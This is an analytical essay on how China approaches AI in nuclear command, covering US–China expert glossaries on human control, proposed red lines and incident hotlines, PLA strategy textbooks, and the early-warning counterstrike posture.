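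People involved in the talks have claimed some credit for the Xi–Biden statement of November 2024. Kahl told the webinar that the participants had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and were proud to see the two presidents endorse the principle. Forrest went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". Qi Haotian of Peking University, another member, writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

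Forrest's version is hard to believe. There were two parallel glossaries rather than a common one, and neither had an entry on nuclear launch. They came out on 30 August 2024, when Washington had already been publicly asking Beijing for the pledge since May. CISS's account of the talks' achievements, from April 2024, lists no agreement on nuclear weapons.

Kahl claimed only that the experts agreed before the presidents did, which may well be true. The experts could also have had some influence through CISS, which does commissioned research for the Foreign Ministry. But nobody has published evidence that the talks changed what Xi was willing to say.

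### Two glossaries

The Chinese and American participants turned to definitions because they kept finding that they used the same words differently. According to CISS (2023), a joint working group on terminology first met by video on 10 August 2023. By the following spring the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. CISS reported a "joint interpretation" of 25, but each side published its own list. The two lists have different entries for "meaningful human control". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) is right that no agreed glossary exists, but wrong that the Americans have no entry for that term.

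In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese group notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. It takes the phrase to mean that people confirm what an autonomous or AI-enabled lethal weapon does at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike, and that the weapon must not rely "exclusively" on the judgment of sensors or software. The Chinese text is slightly stricter in having people make the "final confirmation" (最后确认). But "meaningful" is rendered as 有目的的, which is closer to "purposeful" and, if anything, less demanding than the English word, since a person can act with a purpose while understanding very little.

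The American entry, in the glossary that Brookings (2024) published the same day, has three parts:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful;
- designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have had proper training.

This isn't official policy either; the Pentagon's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main difference between the two entries is that the Chinese group focuses on when a person must confirm, while the Americans focus on what that person must know. An officer who pressed "confirm" whenever required, without understanding the situation, would come much closer to meeting the Chinese definition than the American one.

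The Chinese entry on "controllability", which the group says is also known as "human control", is more useful for nuclear command. It requires human judgment to be part of developing and using an AI system, and people must be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what the system does. The Chinese text cites the Foreign Ministry's 2021 position paper, so this entry is the closest thing to a scholarly explanation of the official phrase. The definition also covers AI systems of every kind, so software that sorts radar tracks or drafts strike options would have to be under human control whether or not it counted as a weapon.

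The group's entries on the "chain of decision" are hard to reconcile with its other entries. The AI system performs "target confirmation" itself, although under "meaningful human control" people are supposed to verify the target. "Decision confirmation" is a review after the AI has decided, and the entry does not specify that a person carries it out. The most likely explanation is that the group was thinking of drones and air defences and compiled the entries from different sources. Anyone who applied the entries to a nuclear launch would have to choose between them.

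The work has since moved on to AI risk. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military lawyer Li Qiang found no existing Chinese definition of "loss of control" over AI and wrote one. Under his definition, control is lost when a system departs from the goals people intended or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

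Li also suggests applying to AI, by analogy, two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "overall control" if it equips the group and helps to plan its operations. It has "effective control" only if it ordered the particular act. Li does not discuss nuclear command, and his concern about nuclear weapons is misuse, such as terrorists learning from AI how to build them. But the distinction fits a system that launches without a fresh order well. Leaders who built such a system and switched it on would have overall control of it but not effective control of the launch.

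### What China would ban at the UN

China has proposed only one outright prohibition on weapons that use AI. It would cover "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but not "acceptable" ones. The CISS group's glossary quotes the test from the government's 2022 working paper, under which an unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the mission.
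3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that people can't predict.

A weapon counts as "unacceptable" only if it has all five characteristics, so the category is very small. A machine that fired nuclear missiles when its sensors registered explosions on Chinese soil would probably not qualify. Its designers would have set the conditions and targets in advance, so it would not kill regardless of them, and if it followed fixed rules, it would not learn. It would hardly count as "acceptable" either, since people must be able to halt acceptable weapons at any time and use them in line with the laws of war. The machine fits neither definition partly because the government wrote the categories for a treaty on conventional weapons. The government may well object to automatic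 nuclear launch on other grounds.

The government also sought to exempt sensors, arguing that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern when it is outside the "killing chain". It gave drones that gather intelligence as an example, and an early-warning satellite seems similar. But the government also listed observation as the first link in that chain, so a diplomat could argue that warning software is either inside or outside it.

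| Definition | What it asks for | How far it reaches into nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" (CISS) | People confirm at critical points, including just before a strike | Missiles and launch systems that contain AI, but not AI advice to leaders |
| "Controllability" (CISS) | People can direct, evaluate and stop the system | Any AI system, including warning and planning software |
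| "Meaningful human control" (Brookings) | People decide with enough information, using tested weapons | The launch order and the information behind it |
| "Unacceptable" weapons (China at the UN) | A ban on weapons with all five characteristics | Almost nothing |

### Sun Chenghao's case for red lines

Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who worked on the glossary, made the most direct Chinese argument about AI in nuclear command in the June 2026 volume by Xiao and colleagues. The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

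1. Xi and Biden drew a clear red line in 2024, when they agreed that nuclear weapons must stay under human control. The two countries can build on it.
2. Nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness, trust is low and verification is hard. The governments should therefore deepen the principle they share before they rush into military talks or technical cooperation.
3. A complete ban on AI in NC3 is "unrealistic".
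4. Combining AI with nuclear systems may have benefits, and both sides should consider them.
5. The two sides can identify specific risks by breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into steps of deployment and decision.
6. They should therefore agree on red lines that both can accept.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise, but Sun gives no reason for it. Kahl had given one in November 2025, in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a satellite or drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, so a state could not check whether its rival was obeying a ban. That explains why governments would be unlikely to agree to a ban, but not why they should want AI in their command systems. Sun needs the fourth premise to show why they should, and he names no benefits. A reader could accept that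 a ban is unachievable and still want as little AI in nuclear command as possible.

The second premise is also in some tension with the fifth, because breaking nuclear command into steps would require the two sides to discuss how a warning reaches the leadership and who checks it on the way, which China keeps secret. Experts could get around this by discussing an imaginary nuclear state, and unofficial talks are well suited to that. The approach is not unique to China, either. Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for SIPRI, had already called for states to specify the degree of human control and set red lines for AI in nuclear systems.

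Sun does not propose a particular red line in the 2026 essay, but he was more specific in his reply to Sisson, where he used three standard models of how people work with machines. A machine with a human *in* the loop waits for a person's approval before acting, one with a human *on* the loop acts unless a person stops it, and one with the human *out of* the loop acts alone. Sun would hold nuclear command and control to strict versions of the first two. He would let some surveillance and logistics systems move gradually to the third, because they do not directly trigger lethal consequences.

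Read literally, this allows more than Sun can have intended. If a human on the loop were enough for the launch itself, a machine could fire nuclear missiles unless somebody intervened in time, which would break the Xi–Biden pledge. He presumably meant the supporting parts of the system, but he didn't distinguish between them. Early warning is also hard to place, because it is a form of surveillance and kills nobody by itself. It could therefore belong among the systems for which he would relax human control, even though the whole launch decision may depend on it.

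His best point is that governments must be able to demonstrate human control as well as assert it. He writes that in many systems that nominally keep a person in the loop, that person's role shrinks to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". No Chinese official has publicly taken so strong a position on nuclear weapons.

Sun also overstates what the presidents agreed. The 2024 text is about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but he says they agreed that the weapons themselves are always under human control. Qi makes the same change in the same volume, and dates the statement to December instead of November. Both may be using shorthand, but control over the weapons could extend to storage, alert levels and guidance in flight, none of which Xi has promised. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) keeps the original wording.

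### Xiao Qian and Qi Haotian

Xiao also wants red lines, but hers mark sensitive areas in which the two countries can't cooperate, whereas Sun's are uses of AI that both would forbid. She wants governments to stop enlarging those areas so that experts can work together on everything else. She cites the Xi–Biden understanding as proof that security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters of survival, even though nuclear command would seem to be one of the sensitive areas. In her 2026 essay she worries mainly that one government will mistake another's AI malfunction for an attack, and she recommends better channels for reporting major incidents. She does not discuss which nuclear tasks AI might perform.

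Qi comes closest to rejecting the idea of a single line. He argues that the hardest problem for the great powers is that AI is "embedded" at many points in large systems of people and machines, rather than that a machine might end up "controlling the button" or replacing the decision-maker. He warns against leaders relying too heavily on AI's recommendations, or on those of staff and organisations that themselves rely on AI. A leader might never look at AI output and still receive advice that AI had shaped at earlier stages.

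If Qi is right, the Xi–Biden pledge keeps human control over the one step that nobody was likely to automate anyway. That seems a bit too harsh, since the pledge at least rules out replacing the leader, but his description of the problem is more realistic than Sun's loops. However, he doesn't offer a replacement rule. He thinks China and the United States should begin with shared principles, even without benchmarks for putting them into practice, and he devotes more effort to designing a hotline.

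### The proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, two weeks before Xi visited Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who had both taken part in the talks. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang proposed two nuclear red lines: AI must not decide independently to use nuclear weapons, and it must not attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure.

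Jiang's first line largely repeats what Xi and Biden had agreed. His second is new, and it matters because a state whose command network goes down may think a nuclear strike is about to follow. But neither he nor Sisson rules out a cyberattack that uses AI if a person orders it. The year before, Kahl had suggested a stricter pledge, under which neither side would use AI at all to interfere with the other's nuclear command. Kahl's version makes more sense from the victim's side, because officers who lose contact with their missiles will be just as frightened if a human ordered the attack.

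Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The two glossaries show that this risk is real because, even though the experts were not negotiating for their governments, each side still had different requirements for the phrase after five years of talks.

His last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents, over which one government could tell the other that an odd event was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Qi had worked out a narrower version in June. His hotline would not be for settling the crisis or assigning blame. Officers would use it only to establish whether an anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, and they would exchange a short list of facts:

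- when the event happened;
- which sector it affected;
- how confident they were about who caused it;
- any signs of spoofing;
- what they had done to contain it.

China may not answer, as in February 2023, when Chinese officials refused American calls about the surveillance balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has settled its response, which can take days. Qi's short list might help a little, because an officer could pass on technical facts without taking a political position. But the leadership would have to authorise that in advance, and in a nuclear crisis it would probably want to approve even technical facts before an officer shared them.

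Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September, but the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after the summit on 24 September resembles Jiang's hotline. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the summit, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". As with the 2024 statement, the experts published first and the governments acted soon afterwards. American officials had put a similar idea to China's vice premier He Lifeng before the summit, so the experts and officials could easily have reached it independently. Lonergan classes the new arrangements as voluntary confidence-building measures, with no means of enforcement or verification.

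### Three hard cases

**A leader approves the only option that a machine offers.** This satisfies the wording of the Chinese glossary, because the leader gives the final confirmation before the strike. The group excluded only *exclusive* reliance on sensors and software, so a single phone call from a radar officer might meet its standard. The American definition depends on what the leader knows. A single well-explained plan would pass if the leader had good evidence that the attack was real, but without that evidence even a choice of twelve plans would fail. Neither side requires alternatives, perhaps rightly, since a leader can always refuse. The practical question is whether the staff could produce another plan in the time left.

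Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports broad agreement that just approving a machine's suggestions is not enough for human control. Sun would presumably agree, given what he wrote about formal approval. That makes his standard stricter than the one in the glossary he helped write.

**An operator can abort but cannot see the inputs.** An officer supervising warning software might see only its conclusions but be able to switch it off. That would be enough under the Foreign Ministry's 2021 position paper, but not under the scholars' definitions. "Controllability" also requires that the officer be able to evaluate the system. Li Qiang requires oversight to be effective, so by his definition people may have lost control of a machine even if it is working as its designers intended. This arrangement would also fail the American test, because the officer has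 too little information.

An off switch is a poor safeguard in early warning, even though it can stop a drone that is about to hit the wrong house. Turning off a nuclear alarm prevents a disaster only if the alarm is false, and an officer who can't see the inputs can't tell whether it is.

Suppose that leaders have given a valid order to strike a fixed target and that, after release, the missile's software steers it around the defences. The Xi–Biden text permits this, and so does the Chinese definition of meaningful human control, but only if the missile keeps to the target that people confirmed. The American glossary makes the same distinction between a guided missile, which may alter its own path, and an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets by itself.

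"Controllability" leads to the opposite answer, because nobody can suspend or terminate the missile's flight. But that is also true of ordinary ballistic missiles, and the Chinese group presumably did not mean to rule out China's entire land-based deterrent. Sun's and Qi's looser paraphrase also matters here. If the two presidents had agreed, as the paraphrase says, that nuclear weapons must always be under human control, it would at least be questionable whether a missile that chose its own route to the target complied. The new route could, for instance, take it over Russia, where officers monitoring their own warning systems would not know which country it was aimed at.

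## Nuclear forces and AI in the PLA's strategy textbooks

*The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), the textbook for the PLA's senior officers, covers nuclear forces. Recent editions also cover AI in war, but apparently not AI in nuclear command. Many outside analysts nevertheless use the textbook to infer the PLA's intentions.

### Who writes the textbook

The Academy of Military Science published its editions of the textbook in 1987, 2001 and 2013. China's National Defense University published its own in 1999 and 2015, then revised the 2015 edition in May 2017 and August 2020. Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University compared the two revisions in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021). His PLA contacts had suggested that the Chinese university might now handle strategy, while the Academy wrote about lower levels of war. Because different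 institutions produced the 2013 and 2020 editions, differences between them may not only reflect changes over time. Analysts were still using the 2020 edition in 2025 and 2026.

Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, a deputy commandant of the university, led the team that drafted the 2015 edition and both revisions. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and Xiao's team combined the chapters. The 2020 edition has 25 chapters and 452 pages, and its readers are officers at the level of senior colonel and above.

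American sources disagree about how authoritative the *Science of Military Strategy* is. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a US Air Force translation series, presents the 2020 edition as a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. CSIS's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* more modestly calls it an "authoritative study reference". Wuthnow calls the PLA's strategy textbooks "doctrinal teaching materials" and says they aren't doctrine themselves.

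Wuthnow's description best fits how the university produced the book. He thinks the writers probably had access to classified documents, including the "military strategic guidelines", China's formal military strategy, which the CMC has not published in recent years. The postscript to the 2020 edition gives new guidelines as one reason for the revision. The writers could therefore see unpublished policy, but readers can't tell which sentences paraphrase the guidelines and which are a professor's opinion.

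The China Aerospace Studies Institute used an automated translation engine to produce its English version of the 2020 edition. Arguments about AI and command should not rest on the English wording alone, because they can easily depend on whether a Chinese sentence is about "deciding", "assisting a decision" or "commanding".

### Deterrence, command and readiness

The chapters of the 2020 edition most directly relevant to nuclear forces are chapter 8, on strategic deterrence, and chapter 20, on building up the Rocket Force. According to CSIS, chapter 8 shows how the PLA thinks modern technology and dual-use capabilities have changed deterrence.

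The textbooks closely match official policy on who commands the nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the 2013 edition as placing the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was then called, under the direct command of the CMC and the Party's top leadership. The edition also describes the force as having a "special position" in the military because of its nuclear and conventional missiles.

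The textbooks and the government differ on readiness. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, quotes the university's 2015 edition, which calls rapid response "a prerequisite for second strikes" and says missile units should be "always maintaining a state of high alert". The Foreign Ministry's 2026 treaty report describes the forces as being at a "moderate level of alert" in normal times, which fits better with the practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. The university's writers were most likely recommending a higher state of readiness than the leadership had approved. If so, the textbook shows what influential officers wanted, and the leadership may have adopted only some of it.

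The 2015 writers also listed what rapid response depends on:

- strategic reconnaissance
- how quickly the commander judges what the enemy is doing
- the alertness of missile units
- the training of the troops
- the nuclear command and communications system

AI could help with most of these, particularly reconnaissance. But in these passages the commander judges the enemy's actions and is expected to do so quickly. The 2020 edition probably keeps the substance of these passages, since the university kept the book's structure and Wuthnow reports no change to its teaching on nuclear readiness.

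He does report a new section on "strategic reconnaissance and strategic early warning", which comes first in the chapter on types of war operation. The university's textbook calls these operations a "cornerstone of national security" and describes them as collecting, processing and distributing intelligence so that leaders can make strategic decisions. The 2013 edition had already discussed a faster counterattack, possibly launched before enemy warheads land.

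### What the 2020 edition teaches about intelligentized war

The PLA describes its modernisation as a series of stages, in which "intelligentization" (智能化) follows "informationization", the building of forces around sensors, networks and data. According to the 2020 postscript, the university revised the book partly because the form of war was shifting from informationization to intelligentization. Wuthnow writes that PLA analysts had studied intelligentization for years but had only just begun to include it in authoritative teaching materials.

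Wuthnow's definition of intelligentization includes robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons, unmanned systems and big data analysis as well as AI. Under this definition, a missile force could become more "intelligentized" by acquiring a faster, more manoeuvrable missile, without changing how its commanders make decisions.

The new passages are about the wars that the PLA most expects to fight. Chapter 10, on war planning, describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization" whose features are "steadily more apparent" in "informationized local wars". In Chinese usage, a local war is a limited regional one, such as a war over Taiwan. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 edition as making intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm of future conflict". That reading is too strong, because the chapter still treats AI as a growing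 feature of informationized war, the older category.

Most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization as a requirement for building up the force. The changes Wuthnow describes mainly concern equipment and support. The navy chapter dealt with mechanized and informationized systems in the 2017 text, and the 2020 text adds a call for research on "intelligentized equipment". The new chapter on logistics calls for unmanned and intelligentized support.

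| Edition | On nuclear forces | On AI and intelligentization |
|---|---|---|
| Academy, 2013 | Missile force directly under the CMC; discussion of a faster counterattack | Came before the PLA's main teaching on the subject |
| University, 2015, revised 2017 | Rapid response and high alert as conditions for retaliation | Some references by 2017 |
| University, 2020 | Same structure, with a new section on strategic early warning | A reason for the revision, and a requirement in most service chapters |

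The two subjects come closest in the section on strategic early warning, since militaries want AI to sort large amounts of sensor data quickly. Wuthnow's account of the section doesn't mention AI, however, and his comparison includes no passage that gives AI a task in nuclear command. Mayer's essay is entirely about AI in the 2020 edition and never discusses nuclear weapons. Wuthnow and Mayer could both have missed a brief mention in 452 pages, most likely in the Rocket Force chapter. But if the university had wanted to teach senior officers a doctrine for AI in nuclear command, it would very likely have given the subject more space.

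### The commander and the machine

Kania draws on Chinese military writing beyond the textbooks to describe the PLA's general view of how commanders and machines should divide the work. The most authoritative source is a commentary by the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which called on the PLA to develop "intelligentized command decision-making" as part of its command system for joint operations.

Staff officers or sensor operators now do most of the tasks that these writers and researchers give to AI. AI would combine data from many sensors, recognise targets in radar images, track moving targets, help match targets to forces and run war games. Kania also cites a report that the navy planned to give its nuclear submarines an AI system to reduce the commanding officer's workload and mental strain. In all of these uses the commander still decides, but people do less of the work behind the decision.

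PLA authors disagree about the long-term role of humans in command. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to be "human-machine hybrid intelligence", which implies a permanent role for humans. Other military academics think that AI will speed up combat so much that command will have to rely on it, and that it may eventually surpass human intelligence. Some foresee an age of "algorithmic confrontation" between AI systems. Kania concludes that humans might move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and eventually out of it.

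She introduces this forecast with the words "The PLA believes", which makes it sound like policy. But it is a matter of debate, in which a lieutenant general and some military academics have speculated about how the technology will develop, and they disagree. Neither Kania nor Wuthnow quotes a textbook passage that tells commanders to expect to be removed from the decision-making process.

On Mayer's reading, the 2020 edition accepts that operations need some flexibility but presents AI as a way to make centralised decisions faster, without giving subordinates or machines more freedom. This is weak evidence about the text, because Mayer is a doctoral student in business administration and cites a journal article for the claim rather than a page of the textbook. The reading does fit the PLA's habits. In the 2020 edition, the university also added a section on the Party's political work in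 wartime, with tasks such as "unifying the thinking of war participants". An organisation so concerned with what its soldiers think would probably want AI to pass information up to commanders and would be slow to let it act alone.

If Mayer is right, AI would first take over work from staffs and mid-level commanders, who turn information into options and orders into plans. Humans could then do much less of the work while the top leader kept the same authority or gained more.

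The argument that combat will become too fast for people also applies poorly to China's traditional plan for nuclear retaliation. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, but a country that plans to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating can take hours or days if some launchers and communication links survive, so it gains little from deciding faster. The argument is much stronger if the PLA intends to launch before the enemy's warheads land, because the leadership would then have only minutes to decide. The textbooks' teaching on rapid response therefore matters more to the future of AI in Chinese nuclear command than anything the university has written about intelligentization.

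### Kania's 2019 study and what came after

Elsa Kania, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on Chinese textbooks, military commentaries and technical papers for one of the first outside studies of how new technologies might enter Chinese NC3. She started from the premise that China was still building much of its system, including early warning and communications with submarines. With fewer old systems to preserve, it might be more willing than other nuclear powers to try new ones.

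Kania's evidence on AI came mostly from related fields. Researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university had published papers on using neural networks to classify satellite images, and the university had contributed to an international workshop on AI and reasoning from evidence. Several companies had reportedly launched satellites that processed data on board with AI chips, which could shorten the time it takes to find a target. Kania thought the Rocket Force might already be using AI on satellite data to a limited degree, but she found no "unambiguous evidence" that the PLA had put AI into nuclear command.

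Kania was also unsure whether AI would make China's nuclear forces safer. Better warning might make leaders more confident that they would not miss an attack. But software trained on very little relevant data might report an attack that wasn't happening, and an enemy could corrupt the data. She judged that Chinese strategists worried more about missing an attack than about false alarms, and had less experience of false alarms than their American and Russian counterparts.

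The study covered three other technologies. Cloud computing could keep data available after an attack on one site, but it could also put very sensitive information in one place, where a single breach would expose it. Fifth-generation mobile networks might carry warning data faster. Quantum communications, which use the properties of single particles of light to share encryption keys, might one day protect Xi's link to the command centre in Beijing or reach submerged submarines. Kania thought it unwise to rely on quantum communications for nuclear command until tests showed they could survive an attack, because the signals are fragile.

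Later work has supported her main finding. Saalman's 2026 survey still treats AI in the Rocket Force's command system as an expectation. On weapons and sensors, though, Saalman can name systems that are thought to use AI, based on technical, media and industry reports:

- the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, for precision guidance and manoeuvre
- radars, early-warning platforms and the H-6N and H-20 bombers, for decision-making and awareness of the situation
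- the Jilin-1 satellite and a group of five Taijing satellites, for simulation and modelling

This is close to what Kania predicted for guidance and sensing. It is weaker evidence about nuclear forces than it seems, because the DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and an "early-warning platform" may be an aircraft that detects other aircraft. Kania also expected China to put early-warning sensors in space, which it has probably done since.

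Later developments complicate other parts of the study. Kania expected the command system to need improvement because China was fielding more mobile missiles, but she wrote before satellite images revealed hundreds of silos, starting in 2021. Silos are fixed and easy to target, so they give the PLA more reason to want fast warning than mobile launchers do. In 2024, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which conflicts, for that decision, with her forecast that people might leave the loop. Her view that Chinese strategists paid little attention to false alarms also needs some qualification after a 2021 *PLA Daily* column on past ones, though a single column doesn't overturn it.

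### Does intelligentization extend to nuclear command?

There is indirect evidence that China intends to use AI in its nuclear forces. Xi addressed his call to speed up "military intelligentization" to the PLA as a whole, which includes the Rocket Force. According to Kania, the Rocket Force was itself studying the trend towards intelligentized, stealthy and unmanned weapons. The Joint Staff Department, which wants AI in command decisions, also runs the Joint Operations Command Center, through which a nuclear order would probably pass.

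The inference is sound for the missiles themselves and for supporting work such as maintenance. It is much weaker for command, because the PLA keeps nuclear command partly separate. The Rocket Force's conventional units use the PLA's "integrated command platform", a network shared with the other services. Kania found no nuclear unit known to be connected to it, and the nuclear forces have dedicated communications. An order to put AI into the joint command system would therefore not automatically apply to nuclear command.

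The leadership's long preference for strict control, which Cunningham documented, also weakens the inference. The conventional forces want AI largely for speed, which the leadership has been willing to give up in its nuclear forces. This makes the leadership less likely to want software that orders a launch, but hardly less likely to want software that shows it more of what is happening.

Chinese experts' doubts about AI support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence for it. Saalman reports worries that AI could weaken deterrence, speed up escalation, blur accountability and lead to nuclear use or misuse. Most of these worries are about how AI would affect relations between nuclear powers, and few are about whether the software would work. Saalman also notes that China is pursuing the same capabilities its experts worry about, so the doubts have evidently not stopped the research.

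AI could also enter nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there. Kania saw signs that China's conventional and nuclear forces depend on some of the same sensors and information systems, and the Rocket Force is responsible for both kinds of missile. If the PLA added AI to a radar network for a war over Taiwan, and the same network helped to warn of a nuclear attack, the leadership would receive nuclear warnings processed by AI. The officers who approved the upgrade might have seen it only as an improvement to air and missile defence.

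## Early warning and the early-warning counterstrike posture

China built its nuclear force to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Since at least 2013, PLA authors have also written about launching while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, a posture known in Chinese as early-warning counterstrike (预警反击). The Chinese government has never confirmed adopting it, but the Pentagon believes China is building the satellites, radars and ready-to-launch missiles it would need.

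### Four ways to time a retaliation

Nuclear postures differ in how much leaders must know, and how much damage the country has already suffered, when they order a launch.

| Posture | When the missiles leave | What leaders must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Riding out an attack | After enemy warheads have exploded, perhaps hours or days later | A nuclear attack has happened |
| Launch under attack | Once leaders are sure an attack is under way; for some writers, only after the first explosions | The attack is real |
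| Launch on warning | Before any enemy warhead lands | Sensors report an attack |
| Early-warning counterstrike, as PLA authors described it in 2013 | Before any enemy warhead explodes | The enemy has definitely launched nuclear missiles |

Western writers use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" loosely, and some treat them as the same thing. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2024 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, treats early-warning counterstrike as the PLA's term for launch on warning. The 2025 edition calls early-warning counterstrike "similar" to launch on warning.

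The 2013 edition of the Academy of Military Science's *The Science of Military Strategy* contains the key Chinese passage on this posture. It states that China can "quickly launch a nuclear missile retaliatory strike" (快速发射核导弹反击) "before the enemy nuclear warheads have reached their targets and effectively exploded", as translated by Gregory Kulacki in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015). The sentence describes an early-warning counterstrike but doesn't use the Chinese term for it, 预警反击.

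It also sets three conditions: China must have the means, the launch must be necessary, and China must have confirmed that the enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it. The Chinese for "confirmed", 确实判明, means something like "truly established". This requires more than a warning alone, though the text does not specify how many sensors must agree or who makes the judgment. Confirming that the missiles are nuclear would also be difficult, since no sensor can see what a missile in flight is carrying.

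Chinese authors reconcile the posture with no first use by treating the enemy's launch, rather than the first explosion, as the first use of nuclear weapons. A Chinese launch in response then counts as retaliation, even though China has not yet suffered any damage.

The 2013 text asserted that launch on warning and the no-first-use pledge were compatible without spelling out this reasoning, but the Pentagon reads the Chinese position the same way. Not all outside scholars accept it. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) gave launch on warning as an example of a first-use posture. The Chinese argument holds if the warning is correct, but if China launches on a false warning, it will have used nuclear weapons first, whatever its leaders believed. Keeping the pledge under this posture therefore depends on reliable sensors.

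### From a textbook sentence to a white paper

The older force had little need for fast warning. Its main sensors for nuclear attack registered explosions on Chinese soil. Cunningham reports that the PLA's official glossary lists seismic waves, electromagnetic pulses and radiation among the signs these sensors detect. Wu (2013) discusses one possible explanation for this relaxed approach, a belief that deterrence does not depend much on the size and readiness of a nuclear force. The 2013 textbook gives a more practical reason, which is that timing matters less in retaliation against cities than in an attack on military targets.

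China's interest in launching sooner predates the textbook. According to the Pentagon's 2024 report, China considered using a warning radar in the 1970s and 1980s so that it could launch its silo-based DF-5 missiles in time, but the radar was apparently unreliable.

Analysts have often taken the 2013 sentence as an announcement. Kulacki (2017), in *Chinese Military Strategy*, reported that some of the sentence's authors told him it wasn't one. They said "can" (可) meant that China could launch on warning without breaking its pledge, not that it had the technical ability or the intention to do so. They were writing for political leaders and the rest of the defence establishment, who would not need this explained, and they hadn't considered how foreigners would read it. They may have had reasons to play the sentence down when speaking to a foreign visitor four years later, but their account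 fits the Academy's role, since the Academy neither assesses China's technical capabilities nor announces policy.

Kulacki also wrote that the worry behind the sentence was a pre-emptive American strike. American counterparts had told Chinese strategists in person that the United States would not rule one out at the start of a war. China could respond by building a much larger force or by preparing to launch faster. Chinese experts told him that a larger force would take much time and effort, and a missile engineer said that China's existing missiles were not designed for continuous alert. China has since enlarged its force considerably and appears to be preparing to launch faster too.

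Later Chinese texts are mostly less explicit than the 2013 sentence:

- In a 2015 white paper on military strategy, the government gave priority to strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response.
- Cunningham cites National Defense University's textbook of the same year when she discusses a possible Chinese shift to launch under attack.
- In the university's 2020 edition, according to the Jamestown Foundation, reacting rapidly is critical to limiting losses and to seizing the initiative in a counterattack. "Strategic early warning" there covers cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as well as ballistic missiles.
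- Kyodo News' *China can launch nuclear counterattacks within minutes* (2020) describes a paper by a former Chinese officer, who wrote that China can detect incoming nuclear missiles and strike back before they land.

The officer's paper makes the strongest claim, and foreign experts told Kyodo that it might mean China had completed a warning system. That inference was probably premature, because four years later the Pentagon still described the PLA as working towards an early-warning counterstrike posture. Kulacki's conversation is another reason to interpret the word "can" cautiously.

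The most authoritative recent text is the November 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office. It lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving, along with command and control, the ability to penetrate missile defences, and survivability. The Arms Control Association judges that the passage "falls short of confirming" the American claim about launch on warning.

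The list can't show that the posture has changed, because it has changed so little in a decade. It is nearly the same as the 2013 textbook's list of capabilities to improve, which were command and control, early warning, rapid response, penetration and survivability, and it overlaps with the 2015 white paper. Warning also has other uses. Cunningham cites a 2001 PLA study guide under which the missile force would raise its alert on warning of an imminent attack, to help it survive, and missile defences need warning too. In the newer white paper, the government also commits China to "striking only after being attacked", but it doesn't say whether a country counts as attacked once its enemy has launched.

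Beijing may not want to be clearer about its posture. The 2013 text recommended some ambiguity about the scale and timing of Chinese retaliation, to make an opponent's decisions harder. Some Chinese experts are uneasy about the move toward higher readiness. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at CISS, argued that false alarms become more likely when the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was criticising Biden's nuclear policy, but the Jamestown Foundation thinks he was indirectly criticising China's too. The Chinese government has itself called on other countries to give up launch on warning.

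### What the Pentagon thinks China has built

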